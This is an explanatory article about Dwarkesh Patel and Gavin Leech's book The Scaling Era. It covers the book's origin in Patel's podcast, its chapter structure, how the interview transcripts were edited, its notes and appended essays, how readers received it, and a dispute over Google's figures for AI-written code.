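# The Scaling Era by Dwarkesh Patel: how the book was made and how it is built

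## What is The Scaling Era, and how did a podcast become a book?

*The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* is a book by Dwarkesh Patel, host of an interview show called the Dwarkesh Podcast, with Gavin Leech, a machine-learning researcher. Stripe Press published it in 2025. Most of it consists of question-and-answer excerpts, each from a single interview, arranged in thematic chapters. AI researchers, company heads and a few economists and writers discuss how current AI works and where it may lead. The phrase "podcast anthology", from Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, describes the book more accurately than Stripe Press's advertisement of it as "the first comprehensive and contemporary portrait" of the technology.

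### Language models and scaling

The AI in the book's subtitle is mainly the large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, it can answer questions, write and code. During training, the model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A correction procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training repeats this process an enormous number of times to reduce the loss, which is the average prediction error.

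Scaling means improving such models by making them larger and using more data and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The rival approach is to build human insight into the program. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that computation had always beaten that approach in the long run. Arena traces much of the book's discussion of scaling to this essay, which Patel and Leech reprint in an appendix.

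Sutton argued from history. Between 2020 and 2022, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind added measurements of what are now known as scaling laws, which predict how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as compute, data and model size grow. In the simplest version, L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent. That gain is modest, but a company can estimate it before spending the money.

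A lower loss is only useful if it brings useful abilities with it. Patel argued that it does in a July 2025 interview, Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*. The text that models learn to predict includes scientific papers and computer code, so a model that predicts all of it very well has presumably had to learn some science and programming. Patel had asked many researchers on his own podcast why the loss falls so smoothly, but he said on Limitless, "I don't think we understand."

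By some estimates, the compute used to train the leading system has grown fourfold every year for a decade. That comes to roughly a millionfold, though Patel put it more loosely at hundreds of thousands of times. The growth therefore began well before 2019, and the case for starting an era that year rests more on what people in the field came to believe. In about 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of its rival Anthropic, wrote an internal memo titled "Big Blob of Compute". Sutton's essay and OpenAI's GPT-2 model followed in 2019, and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. 2019 is a reasonable starting point, though 2018 or 2020 could also be chosen.

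### From The Lunar Society to a podcast about AI

Patel recorded the first episode in a dorm room at the University of Texas at Austin in 2020, when he was 19 and the Covid pandemic was in its first months. His guest was Bryan Caplan, a George Mason University economist he had emailed out of the blue about three of Caplan's books. Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story* reproduces a passage from a New York Times profile that tells this story and says Caplan was impressed that Patel had "his own close-reading questions". Patel was then introduced to other George Mason economists. *Dwarkesh!* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog run by two George Mason economists, endorses the account.

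The show was then called *The Lunar Society*, after the eighteenth-century Birmingham club where industrialists and natural philosophers discussed science and invention. AI was at most one of its many subjects. In an early feed, Patel promised interviews with "economists, scientists, and philosophers about their big ideas". Episode 18, with the finance writer Byrne Hobart, covered economic stagnation, drug regulation and embryo selection.

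The podcast nearly ended several times. In the 2024 post *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, Patel recalls leaving college with no job lined up and a few hundred listeners. One of them, Anil Varanasi, co-founder of a network-equipment company, asked what six months of full-time podcasting and blogging would cost. Patel said $10,000, which seemed high for someone living with their parents, and Varanasi paid. The Times profile puts this earlier, when Patel had published a single episode. Patel then moved to San Francisco and began building demo products on OpenAI's models, thinking of founding a start-up. "I was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years," Patel writes.

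The podcast turned to AI in early 2023. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and within a few months, according to American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, Patel had released interviews with guests including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI. AI took up more and more of the show, but Patel kept covering other subjects, and his most popular guest is Sarah Paine, a historian. Arena reports that the show grew from tens of thousands of YouTube subscribers at the start of 2024 to a million by the autumn of 2025.

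During these years Patel spent up to two weeks preparing for each guest, reading the guest's work and talking to other people about it, and in 2024 was releasing about one episode every other week. Patel also disliked stopping a conversation to explain things. The 2024 post calls the "let's back up and explain for the audience" routine annoying and patronizing, and points to a very technical episode with two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that did better than interviews with famous chief executives. After that episode, though, several listeners independently wrote blog posts and made flashcards to explain what the speakers had passed over. Patel tells this story in *AMA*, an episode from the day of the book's launch, and says the book was meant to give every interview "a similar treatment". In print, a definition can sit in the margin without interrupting the conversation.

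The book draws on only part of the podcast. American Affairs describes it as the product of more than one hundred conversations recorded from mid-2020 onward, but that seems to be the size of Patel's whole archive, including the history and economics episodes. The same review says the book contains twenty interviews, and Arena refers to "a dozen-and-a-half subjects". Two of the interviews, with the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and the AI-risk analyst Ajeya Cotra, had not appeared before.

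The recordings also span a much shorter period than the title does. If the AI interviews began in earnest in 2023, the speakers are describing 2019 to 2022 from memory. For example, one of the book's most vivid passages is the essayist Gwern Branwen's account of reading the GPT-3 paper in 2020 and concluding that "we are living in the scaling world". Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* dates his conversation with Patel to August 2024.

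### Patel, Leech and Stripe Press

The book is credited to "Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech", but sources describe Leech's role differently. The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *The Scaling Era* names Patel as author and Leech as editor, and NewSouth Books' listing also says "edited by Gavin Leech". *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things*, an interview with Patel on the Core Memory podcast, introduces Leech as co-author. Arena describes the book as "co-written" and identifies Leech as the former head of research for Patel's podcast, but suggests "curators" might be a better word for both men.

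In a CV, Leech lists a post as the podcast's head of research from 2024 to 2025 and writes, "Led writing for our Stripe Press book". Leech also mentions doing research for guests and managing five editors. Leech has a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Bristol and founded Arb, a research consultancy, so was well equipped to write the technical explanations. Patel, who conducted the interviews, said on launch day that "we compiled and curated the best, most insightful snippets", and added that reading the finished book had shown how the guests' insights connected. These remarks hint that Patel did not do all the cutting and sorting alone, though they are slim evidence.

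Beyond this, there is little evidence of who wrote what, and sources differ on the chapter introductions. American Affairs calls them "Patel's own synthesis", Arena attributes them to both men, and Leech's phrase about leading the writing would suggest that he wrote many of the sentences. The publisher also influenced the text. In a comment on the book's Goodreads review page, Leech complains of definitions "I was made to do" and regrets an epigraph that Stripe Press did not approve in time.

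Stripe Press is the publishing imprint of Stripe, which handles payments for online businesses. The Dwarkesh Podcast page for the Branwen interview also lists Stripe as a sponsor.

### Titles, editions and dates

The book came out in digital form on 25 March 2025. *The Scaling Era Book Review* (saahityaedams, 2025), written four days later, gives that date, which matches the date of Patel's launch episode in Metacast's *AMA ft. Sholto & Trenton* (2025). In the episode, Patel announces that the digital version is on sale and the print version is open for preorder. Goodreads reviews therefore start in late March, months before the hardcover was available.

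Booksellers describe the printed book differently, and one early listing makes it look like a different work. The Nile's *An Oral History of the Scaling Era* describes a 312-page paperback with the subtitle "an oral history of large language models", due on 30 November 2025. The Nile's *The Scaling Era* gives the same ISBN for a 248-page hardcover, so Stripe Press evidently changed the title and format, and the paperback seems to have been an early plan. The Amazon link in Leech's CV still contains the old title.

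The hardcover of *The Scaling Era* came out in the United States in October 2025. One Goodreads page and Tattered Cover, a Denver bookshop that lists it at $35, both give 8 October, and American Affairs reports the book on shelves that month. Another Goodreads page gives 1 July, which was probably an earlier target. The book came out later in Britain, where the Portobello Bookshop in Edinburgh lists the hardback for 20 November at £24.99. The Nile, which sells to New Zealand, gives 30 November. There also seems to be an audiobook, since the publisher's blurb in a further Goodreads entry addresses "listeners" instead of "readers".

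### The cutoff of November 2024

According to Arena, the book includes no material from after November 2024, so the digital edition was about four months behind events when it appeared, and the American hardcover about eleven. However, American Affairs names Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, among the people the book surveys, and Patel's interview with him came out in February 2025. Either the editors made an exception or the reviewer was thinking of the podcast.

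Those months mattered because the method of improving models was changing. Developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and the training procedure rewards correct ones. OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, appeared towards the end of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed a couple of months later with R1 and published an explanation of how the training worked. R1 and most later reasoning models came too late for the book. The book does cover the underlying idea of inference scaling, which means using more compute when a model answers, and the saahityaedams review praises that coverage. But the book lacks the 2025 evidence on how well inference scaling worked.

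GPT-4.5, one of the more discussed disappointments of scaling, also came out shortly after the book's cutoff. OpenAI had made this model in the old way, by making it bigger, and Patel told Limitless that it "didn't pass muster" and that gains from this kind of training seemed to be levelling off.

In October 2025 a Goodreads reviewer pointed out that the cutoff was November 2024 "despite the name", and in December another complained of a "misleading subtitle". They have a point, since buyers can expect a book about the years 2019 to 2025 to cover some of 2025, and this one has very little from that year apart from its publication date. Leech, commenting on the same site, concedes that it isn't sane to print a paper book about AI while the subject changes daily. Arena judges the gap more leniently, as a weakness in a comprehensive account but tolerable in a snapshot of what well-placed people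 thought at the time.

### Has the scaling era ended?

In November 2025 Sutskever returned to the podcast and divided the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research from 2026, all give or take a few years. His end date for scaling happens to match the one in the book's subtitle. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) also records his prediction that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. Patel drew on the argument for the episode's title, which Castbox's *Dwarkesh Podcast* page lists as "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research".

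Patel had earlier expected scaling to end somewhat later. Compute cannot grow fourfold a year for ever, and in the Limitless interview Patel estimated that training would reach the limits of available energy, advanced chip manufacturing and money by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. Patel therefore expected scaling to become unaffordable, whereas Sutskever expected it to stop producing worthwhile gains. Leech took a position between the two in February 2026, in Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*. "I am genuinely uncertain," Leech said. Leech suspected that another trillion dollars' worth of scaling would still produce improvements, but that nobody was ready to spend it. American Affairs described the era that same month as "certainly not over yet".

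Later figures count against the idea that progress in pretraining had run out by 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence" reported how well the company's successive base models predict unseen text, in this case its own code. The evaluation group METR used those figures in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" to calculate that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so more compute alone is unlikely to explain the change. Sutskever's new age of research may be a fair name for this period, when the models' predictions are improving faster than they did in the age of scaling.

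## How were the interviews cut up and rearranged?

Patel and Leech sorted pieces of the interviews by subject instead of keeping their original order. Patel's *Will LLMs lead to an artificial general intelligence?* (2025), an excerpt from the book's opening printed in the magazine Freethink, ends with these questions. Will anyone build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks? If so, how will they do it? Will they regret it, and what happens then? The chapters address these questions in about that order.

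### The eight chapters

1. Scaling: why does scaling improve language models, and will it go on doing so?
2. Evals (short for evaluations): how can anyone measure what a model is able to do, and does a high test score amount to intelligence?
3. Internals: what happens inside a trained model? One Goodreads reader picks out a comparison with MRI scans, which give a picture of the brain that nobody fully understands.
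4. Safety: can people make a very capable system do what they want, and could they stop one that worked against them?
5. Inputs: how much data, hardware, electricity and money would AGI take, and which of these might run short?
6. Impact: what would AI do to the economy and to relations between countries?
7. Explosion: if AI systems can do AI research, how quickly might they improve themselves?
8. Timelines: when will AGI arrive?

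Arena lists the chapters in this order. American Affairs puts Inputs second, which seems to be a slip, though a chapter about what scaling requires would fit there. One Goodreads reader preferred the first three chapters because they had more technical grounding, and thought the later ones read like people's very pessimistic or very optimistic views.

Each chapter opens with an introduction by the editors, followed by what American Affairs describes as about a dozen excerpts from different interviews. The layout resembles a screenplay. At a dozen per chapter, the book would have just under a hundred excerpts, or about five from each of its twenty interviews.

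The editors cut most of the conversations, probably keeping no more than a quarter. American Affairs mentions twelve-thousand-word transcripts, and twenty of those would come to 240,000 words. The book's eight chapters fill about 150 pages. At 400 words a page, a generous estimate given the wide margins, that is 60,000 words including the introductions. One Goodreads reader complained of one-line answers that nobody expands on and wanted more of the discussion found in the podcast.

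### Pages 23 to 27: why does scaling work?

Patel had made this kind of cutting easier by asking different guests the same questions, so an editor could put their answers side by side with little connecting text. In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he asked why throwing compute at "a wide enough distribution of data" produces intelligence. In early 2024, in *Demis Hassabis*, he asked the head of Google DeepMind about the same idea in almost the same words.

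The first chapter begins with this question. American Affairs gives page numbers for four speakers: Amodei on page 23, his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan on 24, Ilya Sutskever on 26, and Carl Shulman, an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on 27.

Amodei's answer is "we still don't know", but on the podcast he went on to offer a guess. A small model can pick up very common patterns in language, such as the way nouns and verbs follow each other. Rarer and subtler patterns form a long tail, and each tenfold increase in scale captures a little more of it. That would explain why larger models do better, though Amodei could not explain why the improvement is so smooth.

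Kaplan, a physicist by training, has a geometric explanation, which Patel said at the book's launch was "about data manifolds". A manifold is a space such as the surface of a ball, which has two dimensions even though the ball sits in three. The theory assumes that real data vary in a limited number of ways, d, and so lie on a d-dimensional manifold. A model with N parameters can divide that manifold into roughly N patches and make a simple approximation within each. The width of a patch is then proportional to N^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to some power of the width, it is also proportional to a power of N, as in the scaling laws. The theory also suggests why improving a model takes so many more parameters. Halving the width of the patches requires twice as many patches when d is 1, but about a thousand times as many when d is 10.

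All of this concerns prediction error. Sutskever then takes up whether scaling will carry over from predicting the next token to genuine reasoning. A Goodreads reader summarises his view as being that good prediction requires knowledge of the world, which is close to Patel's own view. Shulman then turns to biology, in a part Patel described as being about how the scaling hypothesis shows up in primate brains, from chimpanzees to humans. If a human brain is largely a bigger chimpanzee brain, something like scaling has already worked in evolution.

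The sequence makes the answers easier to compare. On the podcast, Amodei mentioned Kaplan's work on manifolds in passing, and about a minute later Patel said, "I don't understand manifolds." Listeners could not hear Kaplan explain it, because Patel had not released that interview. In the book, Kaplan's answer is on the next page. The reader can also see that Kaplan has a mathematical theory of something that Amodei, his fellow founder of Anthropic, says nobody can yet explain. A Goodreads reader who compared the answers thought the manifold one was the least bad and dismissed the rest as "mystic burbling". This is harsh on Amodei, who was simply admitting ignorance, but the arrangement invites that judgement.

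None of these people is replying to the others, however, and the editors missed a good chance to make it seem as if they were. In the same 2023 interview, Amodei said that he had become sceptical of biological analogies, which is an obvious objection to Shulman's argument. That remark probably comes some twenty pages after Shulman's, since brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2025), a blog post of quotations, places the passage leading up to it on pages 45 and 46. A reader therefore reaches Shulman on page 27 without learning that Amodei, the first speaker in the sequence, distrusts this kind of evidence.

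### How much did the wording change?

American Affairs reports that Patel "somewhat cleaned up" the transcripts but left many sentences that run on, break off and restart. Readers have copied a few passages out of the book, which can be compared with the public transcripts.

Gwern Branwen's account of reading the GPT-3 paper hardly changed in the book. A long quotation on Goodreads matches the transcript on Branwen's website almost word for word, including the swearing. But that transcript had already been edited. Branwen says that before it was first published, "we" rearranged some of the questions and removed padding, so the book's editors had less to do.

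The editors also changed little in a passage by Hassabis on synthetic data, meaning training data that AI systems generate themselves. In the book's version, quoted in Goodreads' *The Scaling Era Quotes*, they moved "for example" earlier in the sentence, replaced some commas with dashes and added "through" before "self-play", without changing the meaning. Here too they had a tidy transcript to work from, since the podcast page credits an editor for it.

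Amodei's wording changed more. On the podcast, he called the mismatch between models and brains "a weird thing that doesn't match up". In the book, as quoted on Goodreads, he says "it's weird. It doesn't match up." The book's version is blunter but means the same thing.

Another edit to the same answer is harder to defend. Amodei was discussing the puzzle that language models were, by his estimate, 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the human brain, counting synapses, yet had been trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person takes in. The podcast transcript has "the models are smaller, they need a lot more data". The book, as brettworks quotes it, has "The models are smaller than brains, so they need a lot more data." The added "so" turns two facts into a cause and an effect. The book's next sentence begins "Or perhaps", which makes the weakness of the brain analogy a rival explanation.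 On the podcast, Amodei did not present the two as alternatives, and he soon called it paradoxical that such small models need so much data.

The editors' reading is possible, because Amodei had just described the two facts as "offsetting things" and may have meant that extra data make up for a model's small size. But it gives him a tentative explanation, whereas on the podcast he mostly sounded baffled. The blog's quotation also has an ellipsis where, on the podcast, Amodei compared the puzzle to the Michelson–Morley experiment, a nineteenth-century result that the physics of its day could not explain. Either the editors or the blogger could have made that cut.

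The public transcripts also contain errors. The one for Amodei's episode has "immune feedback" where he must have said "human feedback", and "atom" and "STD" for Adam and SGD, two standard methods for training neural networks. Patel and Leech may have gone back to the recording and heard something the transcriber missed. The editing seems to have been heavier where the existing transcript was rougher, though it is hard to be sure from so few passages. Nobody outside the project can check the previously unreleased interviews with Kaplan and Ajeya Cotra in this way.

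### The Timelines chapter

The last chapter, on pages 167 to 172, gives everyone's answer to the question of when they expect AGI. In the other chapters, the editors put together answers to related questions rather than to a single one. The replies range from 2025 to 2040, and some people declined to give a date. American Affairs calls this a satisfying "apples-to-apples comparison." Arena puts more emphasis on a footnote to the chapter's title, in which the editors warn that "each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI."

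The original interviews show why the warning matters. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that something roughly human-level could arrive in two or three years, which may be the source of the chapter's earliest date. He meant a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person if you talked to it for an hour, and he added that it might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

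Hassabis avoided giving a specific year. He told Patel that DeepMind's founders had thought of it in 2010 as a twenty-year project, that they seemed to be on track, and that AGI-like systems within the next decade would not surprise him. The twenty-year plan implies 2030, while the last remark allows for any time up to 2034.

In his question, Patel said that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave 2028 as his "modal outcome", then added "maybe his median". The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance of AGI reaches one half. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come soon but might take many decades will have a median well after the mode. Two people with the same definition of AGI and the same beliefs could therefore give different dates if one gave the mode and the other the median. Amodei's 2025 or 2026, Legg's 2028 and Hassabis's 2030 are partly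 answers to different questions, even though they seem to cluster around 2028.

Kaplan's estimate differs again because he starts from compute. Arena reports that he expects an AGI training run to take 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times the roughly 10^25 used for the largest models at the time. He thinks developers will reach that scale by 2030, but gives a 10 to 30 percent chance that he is "just kind of nuts".

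His date is a little earlier than the trend implies. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 6.6 years and a 100,000-fold increase about 8.3. Counting from the book's cutoff in November 2024, those increases would arrive in mid-2031 and early 2033. To reach them by the end of 2030, compute would have to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 6.6 a year. The required growth would be slower if counted from an earlier starting point.

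But a company could complete a run of 10^30 FLOP without producing anything that Amodei or Hassabis would call AGI, and a much smaller model might get through Amodei's hour of conversation. So Amodei could say 2026 and Kaplan 2030 without disagreeing. The comparison does support American Affairs' looser conclusion that these people think AGI is years away, not generations, but a reader would have to find out what each speaker meant to conclude anything more exact.

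### Does the arrangement work?

Patel said the finished book showed him how his guests' insights connect. This supports the thematic order only weakly, because he had conducted the interviews and could supply the missing context from memory. His description of the contrasts from page to page was also rather imprecise. At the launch, he said that Amodei on why scaling works comes just before Hassabis on reinforcement learning, but according to the page numbers in American Affairs, Kaplan follows Amodei.

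Readers disagree about how well the rearrangement works. On Goodreads, one reviewer praises Patel for producing coherent chapters after he "cut twenty interviews to pieces", and another says that changing speakers every couple of pages gives the book momentum. Others call it a "hotchpotch" and "unstructured". The saahityaedams reviewer felt the book lacked a narrative hook and found that the dialogue could feel disjointed, but added that the short pieces were convenient to read during breaks at work. American Affairs criticizes the book as dense, because the editors chose the most challenging passages and removed most of what lay between them, so it demands more attention than many of the original interviews.

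Sorting the interviews by subject was a better choice than putting them in chronological order. Patel spoke to most of these people in 2023 and 2024, which is too short a period to show how opinion changed, and a chronological book would have kept returning to the question of why scaling works. The weakness is that the reader often has to work out whether a new speaker is agreeing with the last one, contradicting him or talking about something else. Arena accepts this as necessary for an honest record, since the editors mostly leave the contradictions alone and do not tell the reader who is right. But they could have pointed out more of the disagreements without settling them, starting with Amodei's doubts about Shulman's kind of argument.

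## What did the editors add to the interviews?

Patel and Leech put more effort into explaining what the speakers mean than into pointing out where they disagree. They added a primer on machine learning, an introduction to each chapter, definitions in the margins, footnotes, diagrams, profiles of the speakers, a few reprinted essays, a glossary and a bibliography. About 75 of the printed book's 248 pages come after the last chapter.

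The share looks even larger in the e-book. The saahityaedams review, published when only the digital edition was on sale, put the references and glossary at about half the book. E-books rarely have usable margins, so the notes printed beside the text have probably moved to the end.

### The primer, the introductions and the profiles

The primer, on pages 15 to 18, explains terms that the speakers mostly leave undefined. Among its topics, American Affairs mentions parameters and the difference between pre-training and post-training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The resulting model can continue a document but is not very good at following instructions. In post-training, developers therefore train it further, for example on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. The distinction helps with the first chapter because the original scaling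 laws describe only pre-training.

The book also has diagrams of the inputs that go into training a model. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who appears in the book, told Patel at the launch that the introduction and its diagrams stood out for being accessible, though Bricken is a friend of Patel's and already knew the subject. American Affairs calls the primer dense, which seems plausible because it has only four pages to prepare newcomers for material such as Jared Kaplan's discussion of manifolds.

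The same review compares the primer to a dramatis personae, the list of characters at the front of a play, but with concepts instead of people. The speaker profiles are at the back of the printed book, on pages 179 to 184, with about a third of a page for each speaker. An early contents list from the Australian bookseller Better Read has them straight after the preface. Moving them put the ideas first, but a reader who meets Carl Shulman's argument about primate brains on page 27 now has to turn ahead about 150 pages to find out who he is and how much expertise he is likely to have on the subject.

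The chapter introductions give background on each subject, such as what a benchmark is (a standard set of test questions for comparing models). The editors' prose is easier to follow than most of the conversations. In the extract in Freethink, Patel recalls that twentieth-century computers were superhumanly fast and precise but could not apply common sense to a slightly ambiguous request. Language models have something like the opposite problem. They can attempt almost anything, but people who work with them learn to doubt the results. In a line that Arena quotes, the editors compare this to working with "a brilliant but sometimes amnesiac coworker". That comparison may help a newcomer more than a formal definition would.

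### How the margin definitions work

Patel got the idea for the notes from the blog posts and flashcards that listeners made after his episode with Bricken and Sholto Douglas. Stripe Press set the conversations in a narrow column, leaving room for definitions beside the words they explain. Longer explanations go in footnotes, which American Affairs says fill the bottom halves of pages.

According to Arena, one of the terms the editors define is "residual stream". It comes from research on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through dozens of layers. Each layer calculates a second list and adds it to the first, so if x is the list that reaches a layer and f(x) is the layer's calculation, the next layer receives x + f(x). The residual stream is this running total. For the word "bank",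 the total might at first fit both the money and river meanings, until a layer uses the nearby word "muddy" to add numbers that favour the river meaning.

Readers who skip the term can still get the gist of a conversation about a model's internals, but they will miss one reason researchers can take models apart. Since each layer adds a contribution to the total, a researcher can leave one out and see which predictions get worse. This is a form of ablation, a term the notes also explain, according to one Goodreads reader who describes the definitions as running from "Ablate" to "XOR operations".

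A term like XOR needs a footnote because a definition short enough for the margin doesn't explain why people discussing AI mention it. XOR is the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true. It usually comes up because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a simple neural network with one layer cannot compute it, and their book helped to put researchers off neural networks for years.

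The publisher's description on Apple Books lists "over 170 definitions and visualizations", while Leech says there are 140 definitions. If both are right, the book has at least about 30 diagrams and charts. That averages nearly one new definition per page and one picture about every five pages across the chapters.

### The reprinted essays

The appendix includes Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", an excerpt from Gwern Branwen's "The Scaling Hypothesis", and "On the Broad Success of Transformers" by Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger. Leech was delighted to give Branwen and Nostalgebraist one of their first appearances in a commercially published book. Both had been writing online for years, and much of the argument about scaling took place on blogs like theirs.

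Sutton's essay describes how researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into programs. This helped for a while, but as computing got cheaper, general methods that could use more of it, chiefly search and learning, eventually did better. For example, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied more on massive search than on imitating how grandmasters think.

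Arena takes the lesson to be that changing a model's architecture improves it far less than scaling it up. Sutton's claim is narrower. He objects to building people's ideas about their own thinking into programs, and a new architecture can be what lets a program use more computation. He doesn't discuss large language models, so applying the lesson to them requires a further argument.

Branwen's essay, written after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, starts from what a model has to learn to predict text a little better. A model first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar. By then its text is fluent and most of the possible reduction in loss has already happened. The remaining errors are rare but important. For example, a model that has a character speak in chapter three of a novel after dying in chapter one may mispredict only a few words in thousands. To remove such errors, it has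 to keep track of who is alive, what caused what and whether an argument follows. Branwen therefore expected bigger models of much the same design to reduce the loss further, and expected even small reductions to bring large gains in ability.

In *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Branwen later reread older AI papers with this in mind and wrote that "the Bitter Lesson is bitter for both sides." He had once been keen on using computers to search for better architectures, but concluded that this had wasted compute compared with scaling up a standard model. He also found papers that had the right idea, such as training a single model on several kinds of data, but whose authors hadn't had enough data or compute.

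The title of Nostalgebraist's essay refers to a question that Sutton's essay leaves open. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, and others soon found that nearly the same design worked for images, sound and protein structures. The transformer may be special, or several other designs might have done as well with the same money and attention. The answer affects how much credit scaling deserves. One Goodreads reader, who says Nostalgebraist's essay concludes the book, found it "incredibly thought provoking" on scaling laws and AI research.

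Sutton and Branwen both favour scaling. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) gives the other side more room because he wrote it as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. One of the sceptic's main worries is that developers will run out of good text to train on. Patel argued that if scaling continues to work, AI that can automate most mental work could arrive by 2040 or much sooner, and that if it doesn't, the path looks much longer and harder. The publisher's description mentions only essays "from other writers", so it is unclear whether the appendix also includes Patel's.

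### Who is the book for?

At the launch, Bricken asked Patel why his mother should read the book. Patel cited the importance of the questions and the range of fields the book covers, and Douglas joked that his parents would finally understand what he did for a living. The publisher advertises the book as "a standalone introduction to the technology".

Reviewers disagreed about how much the editors explain. Matthew Hutson, writing in the Wall Street Journal on 13 September 2025, found the notes staccato and the intended audience unclear, since the editors define terms as basic as "learning". A reviewer in the AI Policy Bulletin wrote that the book "doesn't define terms or pause for context, it immerses you." On Goodreads, Leech answered that the book has 140 definitions and that the same reviewer had called the glossary one of its most valuable components. He added that other reviewers had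 attacked him for defining "learning", which he says he was made to do.

Leech is right about the Bulletin's sentence, at least if the reviewer meant it literally. It fairly describes the conversations, in which nobody stops to explain much, but the explanations are right beside them. He could also have defended "learning" instead of disowning it. In machine learning, the word refers only to adjusting parameters during training, which involves no understanding in the ordinary sense. Readers will notice that they don't know what a residual stream is, but they may take "learning" in its everyday sense and be misled without realizing it.

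Hutson also objected to describing brains in bits and operations per second, because he thought these measures don't apply and create false hope of a comparison. Leech replied sarcastically that he had now learned that computational neuroscience was a fake field. Leech has a point, since neuroscientists do make such estimates. But the estimates differ by factors of thousands, depending on how much of a neuron's activity counts as computation, so a single figure would seem much more certain than it is.

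The Goodreads reviews suggest that the notes help most when a reader already knows something about AI. One reviewer, writing in Hebrew, found the conversations so full of jargon that going back and forth to the notes became frustrating, and gave up on the most technical parts. Another thought the book ideal for someone who has heard of LLMs and inference (running a trained model) but not the finer points of scaling laws, and said a computer science degree was more than enough preparation. Exceptions include a self-described "non-tech/AI person" who reported learning a huge amount and praised the definitions.

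These readers chose to read a book about AI, so they probably make it look more accessible than it would be to Bricken's mother. One wondered how many people the book was for, since anyone able to follow it was probably already listening to the podcast. A good answer is that listeners may read it to understand the podcast better, as one Norwegian reader did to keep up with Patel's later interviews with Sutton and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. This fits the origin of the notes, since the flashcards also came from listeners who wanted to understand more.

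### Does AI write half of Google's code?

One Goodreads reader accused the editors of misrepresenting evidence to make AI look more impressive. The reader's example was the book's claim that "At Google, LLMs now complete 50 percent of code characters." Google had also reported that its engineers accepted 37 percent of the AI's suggestions. Leech took the objection to be that the 50 percent counted everything the AI suggested, so engineers used only 37 percent of that, or about 18 percent of the code. He conceded that Google's wording was unclear but said that the company's graph supported the book.

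The source is *AI in software engineering at Google*, a June 2024 post by two Google engineers, Chandra and Tabachnyk. They define AI's share of the code as A / (A + T), where A is the number of characters in suggestions that engineers accepted and T is the number they typed. The graph plots the same fraction. The 37 percent figure is instead the proportion of suggestions that engineers accepted, among those that stayed on screen for more than three-quarters of a second.

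Suppose the system shows an engineer 100 suggestions of 50 characters each. The engineer accepts 37 of them, which adds 1,850 characters, and types another 1,850. The acceptance rate is 37 percent, and AI's share is 1,850 out of 3,700 characters, or 50 percent. That 50 percent already excludes the 63 rejected suggestions, so multiplying it by 37 percent would subtract them twice.

Google's earlier results also show that the acceptance rate and AI's share of the code can change separately. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported an acceptance rate of 25 percent when AI was adding 2.6 percent of the code. By 2024 the acceptance rate had risen by about half and AI's share roughly nineteenfold, though Google may have measured the share differently in the two years.

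Leech is therefore right about the 37 percent. But the book's sentence, at least as the reader quotes it, leaves out a more important fact, which is that Chandra and Tabachnyk do not count characters that engineers copied and pasted. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share in March 2025 was 70.6 percent without pasted text and 28.7 percent with it, even after very long pastes were excluded. This implies that nearly 60 percent of the characters counted were pasted. If engineers pasted at the same rate in 2024, the book's 50 percent would drop to about 20. That is close to the 18 percent that Leech rejected, but only by coincidence.

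Leech made the claim stronger in his reply, saying models were "writing 50% of new Google code". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts Google's own figure for new code at 25 percent in October 2024, a month before the book's cutoff. The figure reached 50 percent only by the autumn of 2025, around when the hardcover came out. The book's sentence would have been accurate if the editors had added "not counting pasted text".

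## Who speaks in the book, and who does not?

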